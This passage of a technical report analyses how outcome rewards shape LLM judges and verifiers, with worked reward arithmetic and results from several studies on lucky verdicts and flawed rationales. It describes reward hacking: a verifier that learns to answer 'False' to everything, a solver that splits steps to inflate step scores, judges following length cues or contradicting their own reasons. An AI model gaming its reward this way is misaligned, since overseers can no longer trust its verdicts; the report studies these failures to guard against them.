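On Pass@K, the base model Qwen2.5-32B caught up with a version trained on outcome rewards as K increased. On CoT-Pass@K, the trained version kept its lead for every K up to 1,024 on problems from the AIME 2024 and 2025 mathematics competitions. The lead was less clear on easier benchmarks, and the trained version showed no improvement on one that includes many physics problems. These results support the theorem for mathematics. However, an 8-billion-parameter model assessed the reasoning, and its verdicts could have been correct by luck. Wen and colleagues had it assess each attempt several times and checked some of the hardest cases by hand.

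### From solving problems to judging

Wen and colleagues proved their theorem for problem solving, so applying it to judges is an inference. The algebra still works if the "answer" is the verdict and "sound" means that the judge competently checked the relevant property. But α may not exceed β by much for judges, because a judge with a bad basis for its verdict may still be right half the time or more, whereas a mistake in a long calculation usually makes the answer wrong.

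The theorem also classifies outputs by their written reasoning, which may not be the basis for the verdict. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) cut a model's reasoning short at successive points and measured how much the probability of its final answer changed. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 tasks with outcome rewards, and in 19 of them the answers came to depend less on the reasoning. Where the reasoning ended up having little effect on the answer and was too vague to lead a second model to it, a model trained to answer directly did about as well. If a judge's verdict is fixed before its rationale begins, good and bad rationales will earn the reward equally often, so training will not favour good rationales even if it improves the basis for the verdict.

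### Three worked cases

Suppose half of a judge's outputs are sound (p = 0.5) and sound outputs are correct 95% of the time (α = 0.95). For a blind guess between two verdicts, β is 0.5. The mean reward is then 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.725, and since the reward is always 0 or 1, σ is √(0.725 × 0.275) = 0.447. The expected advantage of a sound output is 0.5 × 0.45/0.447, or about 0.50. The table compares this with an open-ended answer that is very hard to guess and with a strong shortcut cue:

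| Unsound route | β | Expected advantage of sound outputs | Unsound share of rewarded outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing an open-ended answer | 0.02 | 0.93 | 2% |
| Blind guess between two verdicts | 0.50 | 0.50 | 34% |
| Strong shortcut cue | 0.85 | 0.17 | 47% |

A two-way choice does make the reward much noisier, as Wang and colleagues say, since a third of the rewarded outputs in the second case are guesses. But the average pressure towards checking is still more than half as strong as for an open-ended answer. The shortcut cue is a bigger problem than guessing. Under Rad and colleagues' equation, going from 50% to 90% sound outputs takes about 1.7 times as long with blind guesses as with an open-ended answer, and five to six times as long with the cue.

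The figure of 0.17 is also too optimistic for most cues. It assumes that the cue has an 85% chance of success on each comparison, but a judge that always picks the longer response gives the same verdict every time it sees a given pair. For that pair, β is either 1 or 0. Suppose the cue points to the better response in 85% of comparisons, and sound outputs are right 95% of the time in all of them:

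| Comparison | Share | β | Expected advantage of sound outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue points to the better response | 85% | 1 | −0.16 |
| Cue points to the worse response | 15% | 0 | +0.95 |

Averaged over all comparisons, the advantage is only about 0.01. When the cue is right, careful judgments do slightly worse than the cue, and dividing by the small standard deviation magnifies that difference. In groups of eight, the average is about 0.08, because most groups on comparisons where the cue is right are unanimously correct and have no effect. Only the comparisons where the cue misleads push the judge towards checking.

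### When the pressure vanishes or reverses

If β equals α, sound and unsound outputs both have an expected advantage of zero. This would happen if the longer response were better in 95% of comparisons, so that a judge comparing lengths was right as often as one that read carefully. Outcome rewards then do not favour checking, and the judge's final habits depend on other features of training.

The judge may still change without a useful reward signal. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) discusses reports that some models improved at mathematics when their rewards were random. One explanation is that the models had already seen the test problems, and training strengthened what they had memorised. Another is that GRPO's limit on each update lets words that are already likely gain more probability, so training can amplify existing tendencies. A judge that already favoured long responses might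 then favour them more.

The pressure reverses if the labels follow the cue, because α and β measure agreement with the labels, not the truth. Suppose hurried annotators usually prefer the longer response. Careful judgments might then match 75% of the labels, and judgments based on length 90%. With p at 0.5, the expected advantage of a sound output is −0.20, so training makes checking less common. Labels from another language model carry the same risk if that model is biased towards length.

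Random label errors are much less harmful. If a fraction e of the labels is wrong at random, the gap between α and β shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2e, so it keeps its sign as long as fewer than half are wrong. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark after training with the rewards reversed for 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% after training with clean rewards. But the rule isn't exact, since Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were reversed.

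### What the two-class model leaves out

Some unsound ways of judging succeed much more often than others. Suppose 10% of a judge's outputs involve a careful check, 30% follow a cue and 60% are guesses, with success rates of 95%, 85% and 50% on every comparison. The mean reward is 0.65, and the expected advantages are +0.63 for checking, +0.42 for the cue and −0.31 for guessing. The theorem still holds, because the unsound outputs have a negative advantage on average. But training reinforces following the cue as well as checking, and guessing becomes less common.

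As the guesses disappear, cue-following makes up a larger share of the unsound outputs, and β rises from 0.62 towards 0.85. Wen and colleagues expect β to fall during training, which would strengthen the pressure towards sound reasoning, but for judges β may well rise and weaken that pressure.

Something similar may happen even in mathematics. When Ding and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, its accuracy increased steadily, but the share of correct solutions with flawed reasoning stayed at about 30%. If accuracy had doubled from 40% to 80%, for example, correct solutions with flawed reasoning would have risen from 12% to 24% of all outputs. Unless the model's reasoning was flawed more often overall, its flawed reasoning must have led to the correct answer more often. Wen and colleagues, using a larger model and a different checker, found that the reasoning behind correct answers gradually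 improved. But after 180 steps, most of their easier training questions looked almost perfectly solved when judged by their answers, while much of the reasoning was still flawed.

Small groups cause a different problem. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) show in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* that when a group has mixed results, correct answers to hard questions get too small an advantage and wrong answers to easy questions too small a penalty. If 10% of the judgments on a comparison are correct, a correct judgment's reward should be 0.90 above the mean, but in a group of eight the gap averages only 0.79. For a judge that follows a cue, the hard comparisons are the ones where the cue misleads, so the correct judgments that could teach it to check get too little weight.

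A more serious difficulty is that the group may contain no careful judgments. If the judge checks carefully 2% of the time, about 85% of groups of eight will contain none. Rad and colleagues' equation also implies that training can't create a route the model never takes, because p stays at zero if it starts there.

Length limits can also make the reward favour a cue over careful checking. Checking takes more words than following a cue, and a judgment cut off before its verdict gets no reward. If a limit cuts off 20% of the careful judgments in the shortcut case, α falls from 0.95 to 0.76, which is below the cue's 0.85. Cutting off 11% is enough to cancel the advantage of checking.

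Pressure to be brief may also encourage guessing. *Double-Rollout Reinforcement Learning with Sampling-based Reward Estimation* (2026) reports an experiment in which two reasoning models were given the first 90% of the reasoning from correct solutions and had to finish it again. Some of the new answers were wrong, which suggests that the original reasoning had been inconclusive and the model had guessed. The problem was worse for short solutions, so rewarding brevity can reinforce guesses even when the answer key is perfect.

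Finally, the advantage doesn't measure how easily a model can adopt a route. In one experiment in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, the checker accepted wrong numbers within a certain distance of the correct one. Accepting only those on one side of the correct number halved the range of wrong answers that earned a reward, yet training went worse, probably because the model could learn to estimate too high or too low. β at the start of training is therefore a poor guide to how a judge will turn out.

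### When an outcome reward is enough

An outcome reward should favour grounded judging if these conditions hold:

- The labels reflect the property that the judge should check, and any errors in them don't follow a cue that it could learn.
- Each cue misleads often enough. In the example with sound outputs that are right 95% of the time, a cue has to fail in more than 5% of comparisons if the trainer leaves out the division by σ. With the division, the figure is about 7% for groups of eight and 14% for very large groups.
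- The judge already checks competently some of the time, and the training data include comparisons that are simple enough for those checks to succeed.
- A complete check fits within the length limit.
- Training lasts long enough for a small average advantage to have an effect.

These conditions concern the basis for the verdict. For the rationale to improve as well, the verdict has to depend on it.

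A verifier that compares pairs of programs differing by a single bug, with labels from thorough tests, could come close to meeting the conditions under which verdict rewards favour grounded judging. Length and layout would be nearly useless as cues, and the labels would depend on what the programs do. A judge trained on ordinary preferences between chatbot responses meets these conditions less well, because length and formatting often correlate with quality and may also have influenced the people who labelled the responses.

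## What experiments show about judges trained on verdicts

Two studies from separate teams at Alibaba supply much of the evidence on whether rewarding verdicts produces well-reasoned ones. Zongqi Wang and colleagues, in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, measured how often correct verdicts come with flawed critiques. Binghai Wang and colleagues, in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, trained the same judge with and without a reward for its reasons. Both teams assessed the judges' written reasons, which may not reflect how the judges reached their verdicts.

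### Flawed critiques behind correct verdicts

The rates of flawed critiques given earlier were measured on HelpSteer3, a dataset in which people choose between two responses and explain their choice. They ranged from 26% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 44% for RM-R1, a small judge with 7 billion parameters trained on verdict rewards. Gemini itself compared each judge's critique with the human explanation.

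These percentages could be shares of all verdicts or shares of the correct ones. A later part of the paper writes the quantity as P(process = 0 | outcome = 1), the probability of a flawed critique given a correct verdict. But the introduction puts the share of correct verdicts with flawed critiques at 20 to 30%, which doesn't fit a figure of 44%. The judges' accuracy on HelpSteer3 suggests an explanation:

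| Judge | Accuracy | Flawed critiques, as a share of correct verdicts | Correct verdicts with flawed critiques, as a share of all verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.1% | 26.1% | 21.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 80.4% | 33.6% | 27.0% |
| RM-R1 (7B) | 65.0% | 44.2% | 28.8% |

The last column multiplies the two before it, and all three results lie between 20 and 30%. The introduction therefore probably reports shares of all verdicts but mislabels them. If so, 44% of the verdicts that would earn RM-R1 a reward come with a flawed critique.

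To check the measure, the researchers labelled 49 critiques by hand, and Gemini's comparisons agreed with 45 of the labels. With so few labels, Gemini's true accuracy could plausibly be between 81% and 97%. If 8% of its comparisons are wrong, all in the same direction, its own rate of 26% could really be 18% or 34%. Models did much worse when they assessed a critique without seeing the human one. Gemini agreed with 36 of the 49 labels and GPT-5 mini with 24, which is no better than chance.

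The choice of measure matters even more than the measure's errors, since two reasonable measures gave rates for the same model that differ by a factor of two. *R-Align* also reports on Gemini 2.5 Pro and HelpSteer3, but finds flawed rationales behind only 12.4% of correct verdicts. It used Gemini 3 Pro to merge the annotators' reviews into one reference and then check whether a judge's rationale captured the reference's main reasons.

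Differences in measurement also explain part of the gap between these rates and the much lower ones in mathematics. For mathematics, Gemini used a reference solution to assess whether the reasoning was valid, whereas for critiques it measured only how much the judge's reasons overlapped with an expert's.

In a smaller check reported in *Critique to Verify* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), people assessed critiques more directly. A small model wrote critiques of mathematical solutions after being given the reference solution, and the researchers kept only critiques that ended in the correct verdict. In samples of 30 from two sets of these critiques, people found 80% and 77% to be correct. So about a fifth of the sampled critiques were flawed despite ending in the correct verdict.

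These rates don't show the effect of training on verdicts, because RM-R1 is also smaller than the two general models, and its size could explain its higher rate. To isolate the effect of the reward, researchers have to compare a judge before and after training, or train two copies with different rewards.

### "Lucky" rejections in a debate experiment

A judge can also reach a correct verdict without any checking visible in its output. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) looked for such verdicts in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. In their experiments, a strong model proposed a program or a puzzle solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. In some versions, a critic first agreed or disagreed with the proposal. The researchers prompted the judges but did not train them, so the study shows how models judge but does not test how verdict rewards affect them.

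Claude Opus read samples of the judges' outputs and labelled how they had reached their verdicts. It labelled a correct rejection "lucky" if the judge had rejected a faulty program without doing the work that would justify the rejection. For the weakest judge, Qwen3-4B, which judged programs, 30 to 75% of correct rejections were labelled lucky, depending on the debate format. The sample had about 20 transcripts for each kind of outcome, so 30% and 75% may represent roughly six and fifteen rejections. No person checked Claude's labels.

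The judge's error counts support the same suspicion without relying on Claude. About 35% of the programs were faulty. When Qwen3-4B saw only the problem and the program, it accepted a faulty program in 11.3% of all cases and rejected a working one in 13.8%. It therefore correctly rejected a faulty program in about 23.5% of cases. Since 37% of its rejections were false, even the correct ones could easily have been wrong.

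A judge's accuracy can reveal little about how much checking it does. When another judge, gpt-oss-20B, saw only the program, Claude found real checking in 67% of its correct verdicts. When the judge also saw the critic's opening statement, that figure fell to 16%, but the judge's error rate rose only from 16.7% to 18.0%. Elasky and colleagues conclude that the judge often summarised the critic's opinion instead of testing it.

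A judge that trusts a reliable critic can be right without being lucky. The critic here was right about 80% of the time in the full debates, so the judge had some reason to follow it. But a judge that only repeats the critic's opinion adds nothing, and its accuracy will change with the critic's. The larger Qwen3.5-35B, by contrast, checked the program in at least 94% of its correct verdicts in every format.

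### A verifier that learned to reject everything

The simplest failure under verdict rewards is giving the more common verdict regardless of the solution. Yang and colleagues trained a verifier to read a mathematical solution, write a critique and answer "True" or "False". The reward depended only on whether this answer matched the label. In one run, about 75% of the training solutions were incorrect, and the verifier quickly moved towards answering "False" to everything.

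The arithmetic of the advantage explains why. Suppose the verifier can't yet tell correct solutions from incorrect ones and answers "False" with probability f in either case. Yang and colleagues didn't divide by the standard deviation, so the advantage is simply the reward minus the group's mean. On an incorrect solution, "False" earns 1 and the mean is f, which gives an expected advantage of 1 − f. On a correct solution, "False" earns 0 and the mean is 1 − f, which gives −(1 − f). The average for "False" is then

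0.75(1 − f) − 0.25(1 − f) = 0.5(1 − f).

This is positive until f reaches 1, so training keeps making "False" more likely. When f is 1, all the answers in a group earn the same reward, so the verifier gets no signal that could change its behavior. It is then right about 75% of the time on this mixture, but none of its rejections is sensitive.

Yang and colleagues solved the problem by training on equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions. The two terms in the formula then cancel, so a constant answer no longer has an advantage. Training became fairly stable, and the verifier's reward and F1 score rose gradually.

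The balanced verifier evidently learned something about correctness. When a solver with 1.5 billion parameters wrote 16 solutions to each problem, weighting their votes by the verifier's scores gave the right answer to 58.2% of problems, compared with 55.7% for a simple majority vote. But balancing only removes the reward for always giving the same answer. If incorrect solutions tend to be longer or messier, a verifier can still earn more than half the rewards by rejecting long or messy ones. To prevent this, trainers would have to balance the data for those features as well.

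### A reward for matching the expert's critique

Preference data are usually balanced between response A and response B, or easy to balance by swapping them, so judges of pairs rarely collapse in this way. Zongqi Wang and colleagues were more concerned that such judges would guess or notice only minor faults. They therefore added a bonus for critiques that resembled the human ones. GPT-5 mini extracted the core arguments from both critiques and computed an F1 score, S. Precision here is the share of the judge's arguments that the human also gave, and recall is the share of the human's arguments that the judge gave. The reward was

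- −1 if the output was badly formatted,
- 0 if the verdict was wrong, and
- 1 + λ × R_process if the verdict was right,

where R_process is 1 if S is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise, and λ, a number from 0 to 1, sets the size of the bonus.

Suppose the expert gives four core arguments and the judge gives three, two of which match. Precision is 2/3, recall is 1/2 and S is 0.57, so the judge gets the bonus. With only one match, S is 0.29 and the judge gets no bonus.

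Of the eight judgments on the advertisements from the start of this report, five were correct, but only three of those were based on counting the characters. Suppose only these three match the expert well enough for the bonus, and λ is 1. The three careful judgments then get a reward of 2, the two lucky ones get 1 and the three wrong ones get 0. The mean is 1, so the lucky judgments have an advantage of zero and the careful ones +1.15. With any smaller λ, the lucky judgments would have a positive advantage, but a smaller one than the careful judgments.

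The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter judge with and without the bonus. Only part of their data had human critiques, so a second model, trained on that part, estimated the bonus for the rest. The judge with the bonus scored 0.4 to 3.2 percentage points higher on each of the seven benchmarks. The paper reports averages of 64.8% with the bonus and 61.6% without it, a gain of 3.2 points. But the seven scores listed for the judge with the bonus average 63.4%, which makes the gain 1.9 points unless one of the scores is a misprint.

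The same experiment gives some support to plain verdict rewards. They alone raised the model's average from 52.1% before any training to 61.6%, a gain about five times as large as the further 1.9 points from the bonus. Guessing can't produce such a gain, but better checking or better use of cues could.

In one test, each judge picked the best of eight programs written by another model. A single attempt by that model was right 77.1% of the time. The judge trained on verdicts alone picked a correct program 75.0% of the time, slightly worse than picking at random, while the judge trained with the bonus reached 86.0%. The gap was much smaller on mathematics problems, where the judge trained on verdicts alone scored 66.0% and the other 67.6%, both better than the 62.9% for a single attempt. This suggests that training on verdicts alone taught the judge something useful for mathematics, but nothing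 that helped it choose among these programs.

The bonus also changed the judge's vocabulary. Its critiques contained 4,436 different adjectives and verbs, against 1,633 for the judge trained on verdicts alone. It used words like "incorrect" and "unrelated" more often, while the other judge more often used "comprehensive", "clear" and "helpful". The more specific vocabulary is encouraging, but a judge rewarded for writing critiques similar to human ones would pick up their vocabulary whether or not its checking improved.

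### Two training runs that differ only in the reward

Binghai Wang and colleagues ran the most direct test of how verdict rewards affect a judge's reasons. They used a measure they call rationale consistency, the share of a human expert's reasons that the judge also gives.

To build it, the researchers took 1,000 comparisons from HelpSteer3, divided equally between code, general conversation, science and technology, and languages other than English. GPT-5 split the human explanations for each comparison into atomic reasons, each making one specific claim, and dropped vague remarks and duplicates. The researchers kept comparisons with three to seven reasons (4.4 on average). They checked 93 of the lists by hand and found them faithful to the original explanations.

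For the advertisements, the list had four reasons: response A leaves out the product name, uses hashtags and exceeds the 100-character limit, and response B leaves out the idea of playing in advance. OpenAI's o3-mini and the stronger o3 both chose B, so a test of verdicts alone would give them the same score. But o3-mini chose B because of its heading and emoji, which matched none of the four reasons, while o3 matched all except the use of hashtags.

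During evaluation, a judge lists five reasons in order of importance. Another language model scores how well each reason matches each human reason, from 0 for no match to 1 for a full match. Each of the judge's reasons can count towards only one human reason, so a single broad remark can't match several. The program picks the pairing with the highest total and divides this total by the number of human reasons to get the judge's consistency. If a judge matches three of four human reasons with scores of 1, 0.75 and 0.25, its consistency is 2/4, or 0.5.

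The best of the 19 models tested reached only about 0.4, which is hard to interpret without knowing how well one expert's reasons match another's. The matching seems stable, since two different language models gave almost identical scores, but this doesn't show that people would match the reasons in the same way.

For the training experiment, the researchers used two base models, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, and trained each in two ways with GRPO. The data and the procedure were the same, and the judges always listed their reasons before the verdict. One run used the standard outcome reward, R_outcome. In the other, the reward was

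R_final = R_rationale × R_outcome,

so a wrong verdict earned nothing and a correct verdict earned only as much as its reasons deserved. R_rationale is average precision, a measure from research on search engines. For each of the judge's reasons that matches a human one, the program takes the share of matching reasons up to that place in the list. It adds these shares and divides by the number of human reasons. If the human gave four reasons and the judge's first and third reasons match, the reward is (1 + 2/3)/4 = 0.42. If its second and third match, the reward is (1/2 + 2/3)/4 = 0.29, so the judge does better when it puts the important reasons first.

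Rationale consistency fell when the reward depended only on the verdict, and rose when it depended on the reasons too:

| | HelpSteer3 | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.251 | 0.239 |
| Verdict reward only | 0.211 | 0.168 |
| Verdict and reasons | 0.372 | 0.253 |

On HelpSteer3, the judge matched the equivalent of roughly 1.1 human reasons per comparison before training, 0.9 after training on verdicts alone, and 1.6 after training on both verdicts and reasons. The rise is unsurprising because the training rewarded almost exactly this quantity. The creative writing test is more informative because different people wrote its reasons and it covers a different kind of task. On that test, the judge trained on both did barely better than the untrained model, but it avoided the large drop that came with training on verdicts alone.

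DeepSeek-R1, another language model, also labelled faults in the individual reasons. The share of reasons that praised one response without comparing it to the other rose from 18% before training to 62% after training on verdicts alone. Style-only reasons and unverifiable reasons also became more common. When the reward covered reasons too, only 0.05% of reasons gave one-sided praise.

Part of that last change may come from how GPT-5 made the lists. It had instructions to keep only points about problems and to ignore neutral statements. A judge that praises a response for a real strength will rarely match anything on such a list, even if that strength made the response better, so training on the lists teaches a judge to name faults. But the reward for the judge trained on verdicts alone didn't use the lists, so they can't explain why its one-sided praise more than tripled.

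Binghai Wang and colleagues suggest that this judge often picks a winner first and then praises it. The result fits that explanation but doesn't prove it. The judge might instead compare the responses carefully before writing, then mention only the winner's strengths because it isn't rewarded for reporting the comparison. Editing tests like those described earlier could help settle the question.

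The learning curves show that both runs earned nearly the same reward for verdicts throughout training, while their scores for reasons steadily diverged. So on the training data, a judge could reach the labelled verdict about as often whether or not it gave the experts' reasons.

The difference appeared on new data. RM-Bench, as described earlier, tests whether judges notice subtle errors and resist style. JudgeBench has 350 difficult pairs on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code, with labels that depend on which answer is objectively correct:

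| Base model | Reward | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Verdict only | 83.6% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | Verdict and reasons | 86.7% | 79.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Verdict only | 84.9% | 75.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Verdict and reasons | 87.1% | 82.0% |

The gains on JudgeBench are the study's best evidence that verdict rewards had left the judges with a worse basis for their verdicts, because these scores don't depend on anyone's view of what counts as a good reason. The smaller model got 32 more verdicts right, and the larger one got 22 more. With 350 pairs and one score for each run, the larger model's gain is only slightly bigger than chance could easily produce.

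The judge rewarded for its reasons may also have scored higher simply because it had more information to learn from. It received several human reasons for each comparison, while the other judge received one label. This could explain the higher scores even if lucky verdicts were never the main problem. A useful control would give the judge trained on verdicts many more labelled comparisons, enough to take as much human effort to produce as the reasons did.

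The researchers then used the two larger judges to train a policy model and tested it on Arena Hard v2, a benchmark of difficult user requests. The ranges are the reported confidence intervals:

| Policy model | Hard prompts | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 12.6% (11.0 to 13.9) | 41.1% (38.8 to 43.3) |
| Judge trained on verdicts | 19.1% (17.5 to 20.9) | 62.0% (60.3 to 63.6) |
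| Judge trained on verdicts and reasons | 21.2% (19.6 to 23.4) | 69.1% (67.5 to 71.0) |

The policy improved greatly when trained with a judge that had learned from verdicts alone. Rewarding the judge's reasons as well led to a clear further gain in creative writing. On hard prompts the intervals overlap, so the gain there could be small or absent.

In one experiment, Binghai Wang and colleagues rewarded only the reasons. The judge then began to give verdicts that contradicted its own reasons, since nothing in the reward made the verdict follow from them. In a related experiment, Zongqi Wang and colleagues dropped the reward for a correct verdict on comparisons without human critiques and used only the estimate from their second model. A judge built on Qwen did slightly better with this than with the combined reward, but the accuracy of one built on Llama fell from 52.0% to 35.6% on the benchmark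 RewardBench 2. The second model had learned to predict a reward that included the correctness of the verdict, so its estimate wasn't purely a reward for reasons.

### Replications and exceptions

*R-Align* repeats the comparison before and after training with different data, a different algorithm and different references. Its researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B on verdict rewards and measured the share of correct verdicts whose rationale missed the main reasons in the reference:

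| Judge | HelpSteer3 | RewardBench 2 | PPE-Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, before training | 45.8% | 24.6% | 45.2% |
| 8B, after verdict rewards | 44.6% | 25.9% | 47.4% |
| 14B, before training | 40.0% | 20.1% | 36.9% |
| 14B, after verdict rewards | 46.9% | 29.0% | 45.7% |

The result for the larger judge agrees with that of Binghai Wang and colleagues. The judge's accuracy rose slightly on all three benchmarks, but its share of flawed rationales rose by 7 to 9 points. On HelpSteer3, the share of all comparisons in which it got both the verdict and the rationale right fell from 44.5% to 40.1%.

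The smaller judge is an exception. Its share of flawed rationales hardly changed, and its accuracy on RewardBench 2 rose from 82.7% to 89.2%. As a result, it got both the verdict and the rationale right in 66.1% of comparisons there, up from 62.4%. Verdict rewards therefore don't always make rationales worse. These results don't explain why the larger judge deteriorated and the smaller one didn't. Each was trained only once, so the difference could be partly chance.

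More capable models generally gave fewer flawed rationales. On HelpSteer3, the rate was 44.8% for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and 11.7% for GPT-5 when it reasoned before answering. Reasoning first lowered the rate for most models tested both with and without it, but raised DeepSeek-V3.2's rate from 24.9% to 29.5%. Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest rate, 5.6%, but that figure deserves little trust because the model had also prepared the references and done the matching. For two of the three benchmarks, Gemini wrote the references after seeing the correct label. Those references are one model's arguments for a known answer, so a judge can have good reasons to disagree with them.

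In *Judging the Justification*, Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026) object to all methods that compare rationales with a reference, because a rationale can differ from the reference and still be valid, or resemble it and still contain unsupported claims. They instead had language models check whether a rationale's claims were true, whether it covered the important differences between the responses, and whether it supported the verdict. They trained two judges on preferences based on these checks, and two more on the same source data using only the verdicts.

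The judges trained with the checks did better again, by about 3 to 4 points on both RM-Bench and JudgeBench. This makes it less likely that the earlier gains came only from imitating human reasons. But the two methods used different training pairs. About 3,000 of the 8,000 pairs in the method with checks contrast two correct judgments, which a method based only on verdicts can't rank.

Sun and colleagues also used a stricter version of JudgeBench, in which a judge must pick the better response in both orders of presentation. Random guessing would succeed on 25% of pairs. The judges trained on verdicts alone succeeded on 39.1% (Llama-3.1-8B) and 48.3% (Qwen3-8B), so they often failed to pick the better response once the order changed. Checking the rationales during training raised these figures to only 42.6% and 52.0%, a gain of 12 or 13 pairs out of 350.

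## Rewarding reasons as well as verdicts

Trainers can combine a score for the reasons with the score for the verdict in several ways. The eight judgments on the advertisements, two of which correctly chose B for bad reasons, show how each method treats lucky verdicts.

Let v be 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. Let q be the score for the reasons, here simply 1 if they are good and 0 if they are bad. The column headings give the number of judgments of each kind, and the cells give the reward, with the advantage in brackets (the reward minus the group's mean):

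| Reward | Right verdict, good reasons (3) | Right verdict, bad reasons (2) | Wrong verdict, good reasons (1) | Wrong verdict, bad reasons (2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only: v | 1 (+0.375) | 1 (+0.375) | 0 (−0.625) | 0 (−0.625) |
| Product: v × q | 1 (+0.625) | 0 (−0.375) | 0 (−0.375) | 0 (−0.375) |
| Bonus: v × (1 + q) | 2 (+1) | 1 (0) | 0 (−1) | 0 (−1) |
| Reasons only: q | 1 (+0.5) | 0 (−0.5) | 1 (+0.5) | 0 (−0.5) |

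The product used by Binghai Wang and colleagues gives a lucky verdict no more reward than a wrong one, while the bonus used by Zongqi Wang and colleagues still gives it the full base reward of 1. With the bonus, the lucky verdict's advantage is zero here only because the group's mean reward is 1. If only one judgment in the group were careful and two were lucky, the mean would be 0.5 and training would reinforce the lucky ones. The bonus therefore discourages lucky verdicts only once the judge is often right for good reasons.

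Multiplying the reward for the verdict by the reward for the reasons has a drawback too. If no judgment in a group has good reasons, every reward is 0 and the judge learns nothing from that group, even if some verdicts are correct. Rewarding only the reasons avoids this, but a judge can then write that response A is too long, choose A anyway and still get the full reward. The judge that Binghai Wang and colleagues trained this way began to give verdicts that contradicted its reasons.

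Some rewards for critiques depend only on the verdict. In *Stepwise Think-Critique*, Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to criticise each step of its own mathematical solutions. A critique received the full reward if its last judgment, on the final answer, was right, even if that judgment was lucky and the criticisms of earlier steps were false. The model recognised 43% of its wrong answers, compared with 21% without this reward.

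The idea of rewarding more than the outcome comes from training models to solve math problems. *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) cites Uesato and colleagues (2022) and Lightman and colleagues (2023) as early work on reward models that assess each step of a solution. Lightman's team needed about 800,000 human labels to cover 12,000 problems, so later researchers used models to check the steps instead.

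Rewards for steps also proved easy to exploit. When Rahman and colleagues based 40% of a solver's reward on the share of steps marked correct, the solver began to split simple operations into many small steps. A solution with one right step and one wrong one scores 50% on this measure, but splitting the right step into nine raises the score to 90%.

### Checking whether reported faults exist

*DeepSeekMath-V2* multiplies a verifier's rewards for its score and its reasons. The researchers collected 17,503 contest problems that ask for proofs, had a model write candidate proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a sound proof with minor errors or omissions got 0.5, and a proof with a fatal error or critical gap got 0. The researchers then trained the verifier to list a proof's faults and give a score. Apart from a check on the format, the reward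 was

R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|,

where s is the expert's score and s′ the verifier's.

This reward doesn't depend on the list of faults. For the proof with a real error in line nine, a verifier that wrongly reports a division by zero in line three still earns the full reward if it scores the proof 0. Unfounded criticism of this kind is common in other settings. In *Counsel* (2026), people checked the faults that two judge models had reported in the work of AI agents and rated only 43% to 63% of the reports "spot on", depending on the judge and the task.

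DeepSeek's researchers therefore added a meta-verifier. Experts rated the quality of the verifier's analyses as 0, 0.5 or 1, and the researchers trained a second model to predict these ratings. It reads the problem, the proof and the analysis, and checks whether each reported fault exists and whether the score fits the faults. An analysis gets 0 if all its reported faults are unfounded and 0.5 if only some are. It gets 1 if they all hold up and the analysis has no other errors. The verifier's reward became

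R = R_format × R_score × R_meta.

The verifier that invented the division by zero now earns 1 × 1 × 0 = 0. If it had also reported the real error in line nine, it would earn 0.5.

Meta-verification removes the reward for lucky rejections but not for lucky acceptances. If an analysis reports no faults, the meta-verifier is instructed to treat the analysis as reasonable "even if there are obvious errors" in the proof. So a verifier that accepts a valid proof without reading it still earns the full reward.

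Adding the meta-verifier can even make accepting proofs more rewarding than rejecting them. Suppose 80% of the proofs in a batch have a fatal error and the rest are sound, but the verifier can name a genuine fault in only 10% of the batch. With R_score alone, rejecting every proof earns 0.8 on average and accepting every proof earns 0.2. With the meta-verifier, rejecting every proof earns only 0.1, while accepting every proof still earns 0.2. That incentive suits a user who wants every objection to be well founded, but it is dangerous when every accepted proof must be sound.

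On held-out proofs, the average rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its proof scores remained as accurate as before. However, the meta-verifier supplied these ratings, and training had rewarded the verifier for raising them. Some of the rise could come from analyses that exploit the meta-verifier's mistakes.

The researchers used the same product to train the proof-writing model to assess its own work. The verifier's score for the proof counts for 76% of the reward, and the quality of the model's self-assessment counts for 24%. A worthless proof with an accurate account of its faults earns 0.24, but the same proof earns nothing if the model declares it correct. Experts graded the finished system's proofs and found that it had fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Their grades don't depend on the meta-verifier's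 ratings, but the paper doesn't compare the system with one trained without meta-verification.

Others have since reused the method. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) includes a nearly identical meta-verification prompt, which its developers used to create training examples but not in the finished system.

*AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared two rewards for a verifier of university-level proofs, one based only on the verdict and one that also depended on the verifier's reasons. To score the reasons, a language model compared the verifier's analysis with an expert's notes. A correct acceptance always earned 1, and a wrong verdict earned 0. A correct rejection earned 1 if the verifier found all the errors that mattered, 0.75 if it found the first fatal error but missed smaller ones, and 0.5 if it missed the fatal error. A lucky rejection therefore earned half the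 full reward, a compromise between the product and the bonus.

The results on 94 held-out proofs were:

| Training | Invalid proofs rejected | Valid proofs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.6% | 76.1% |
| Verdict reward | 67.3% | 65.5% |
| Verdict and reasons | 72.1% | 66.1% |

The verdict reward produced most of the gain on invalid proofs, though it also made the verifier reject more valid ones. Rewarding reasons added another 4.8 points. With so few proofs, this amounts to only a few verdicts and could be due to chance.

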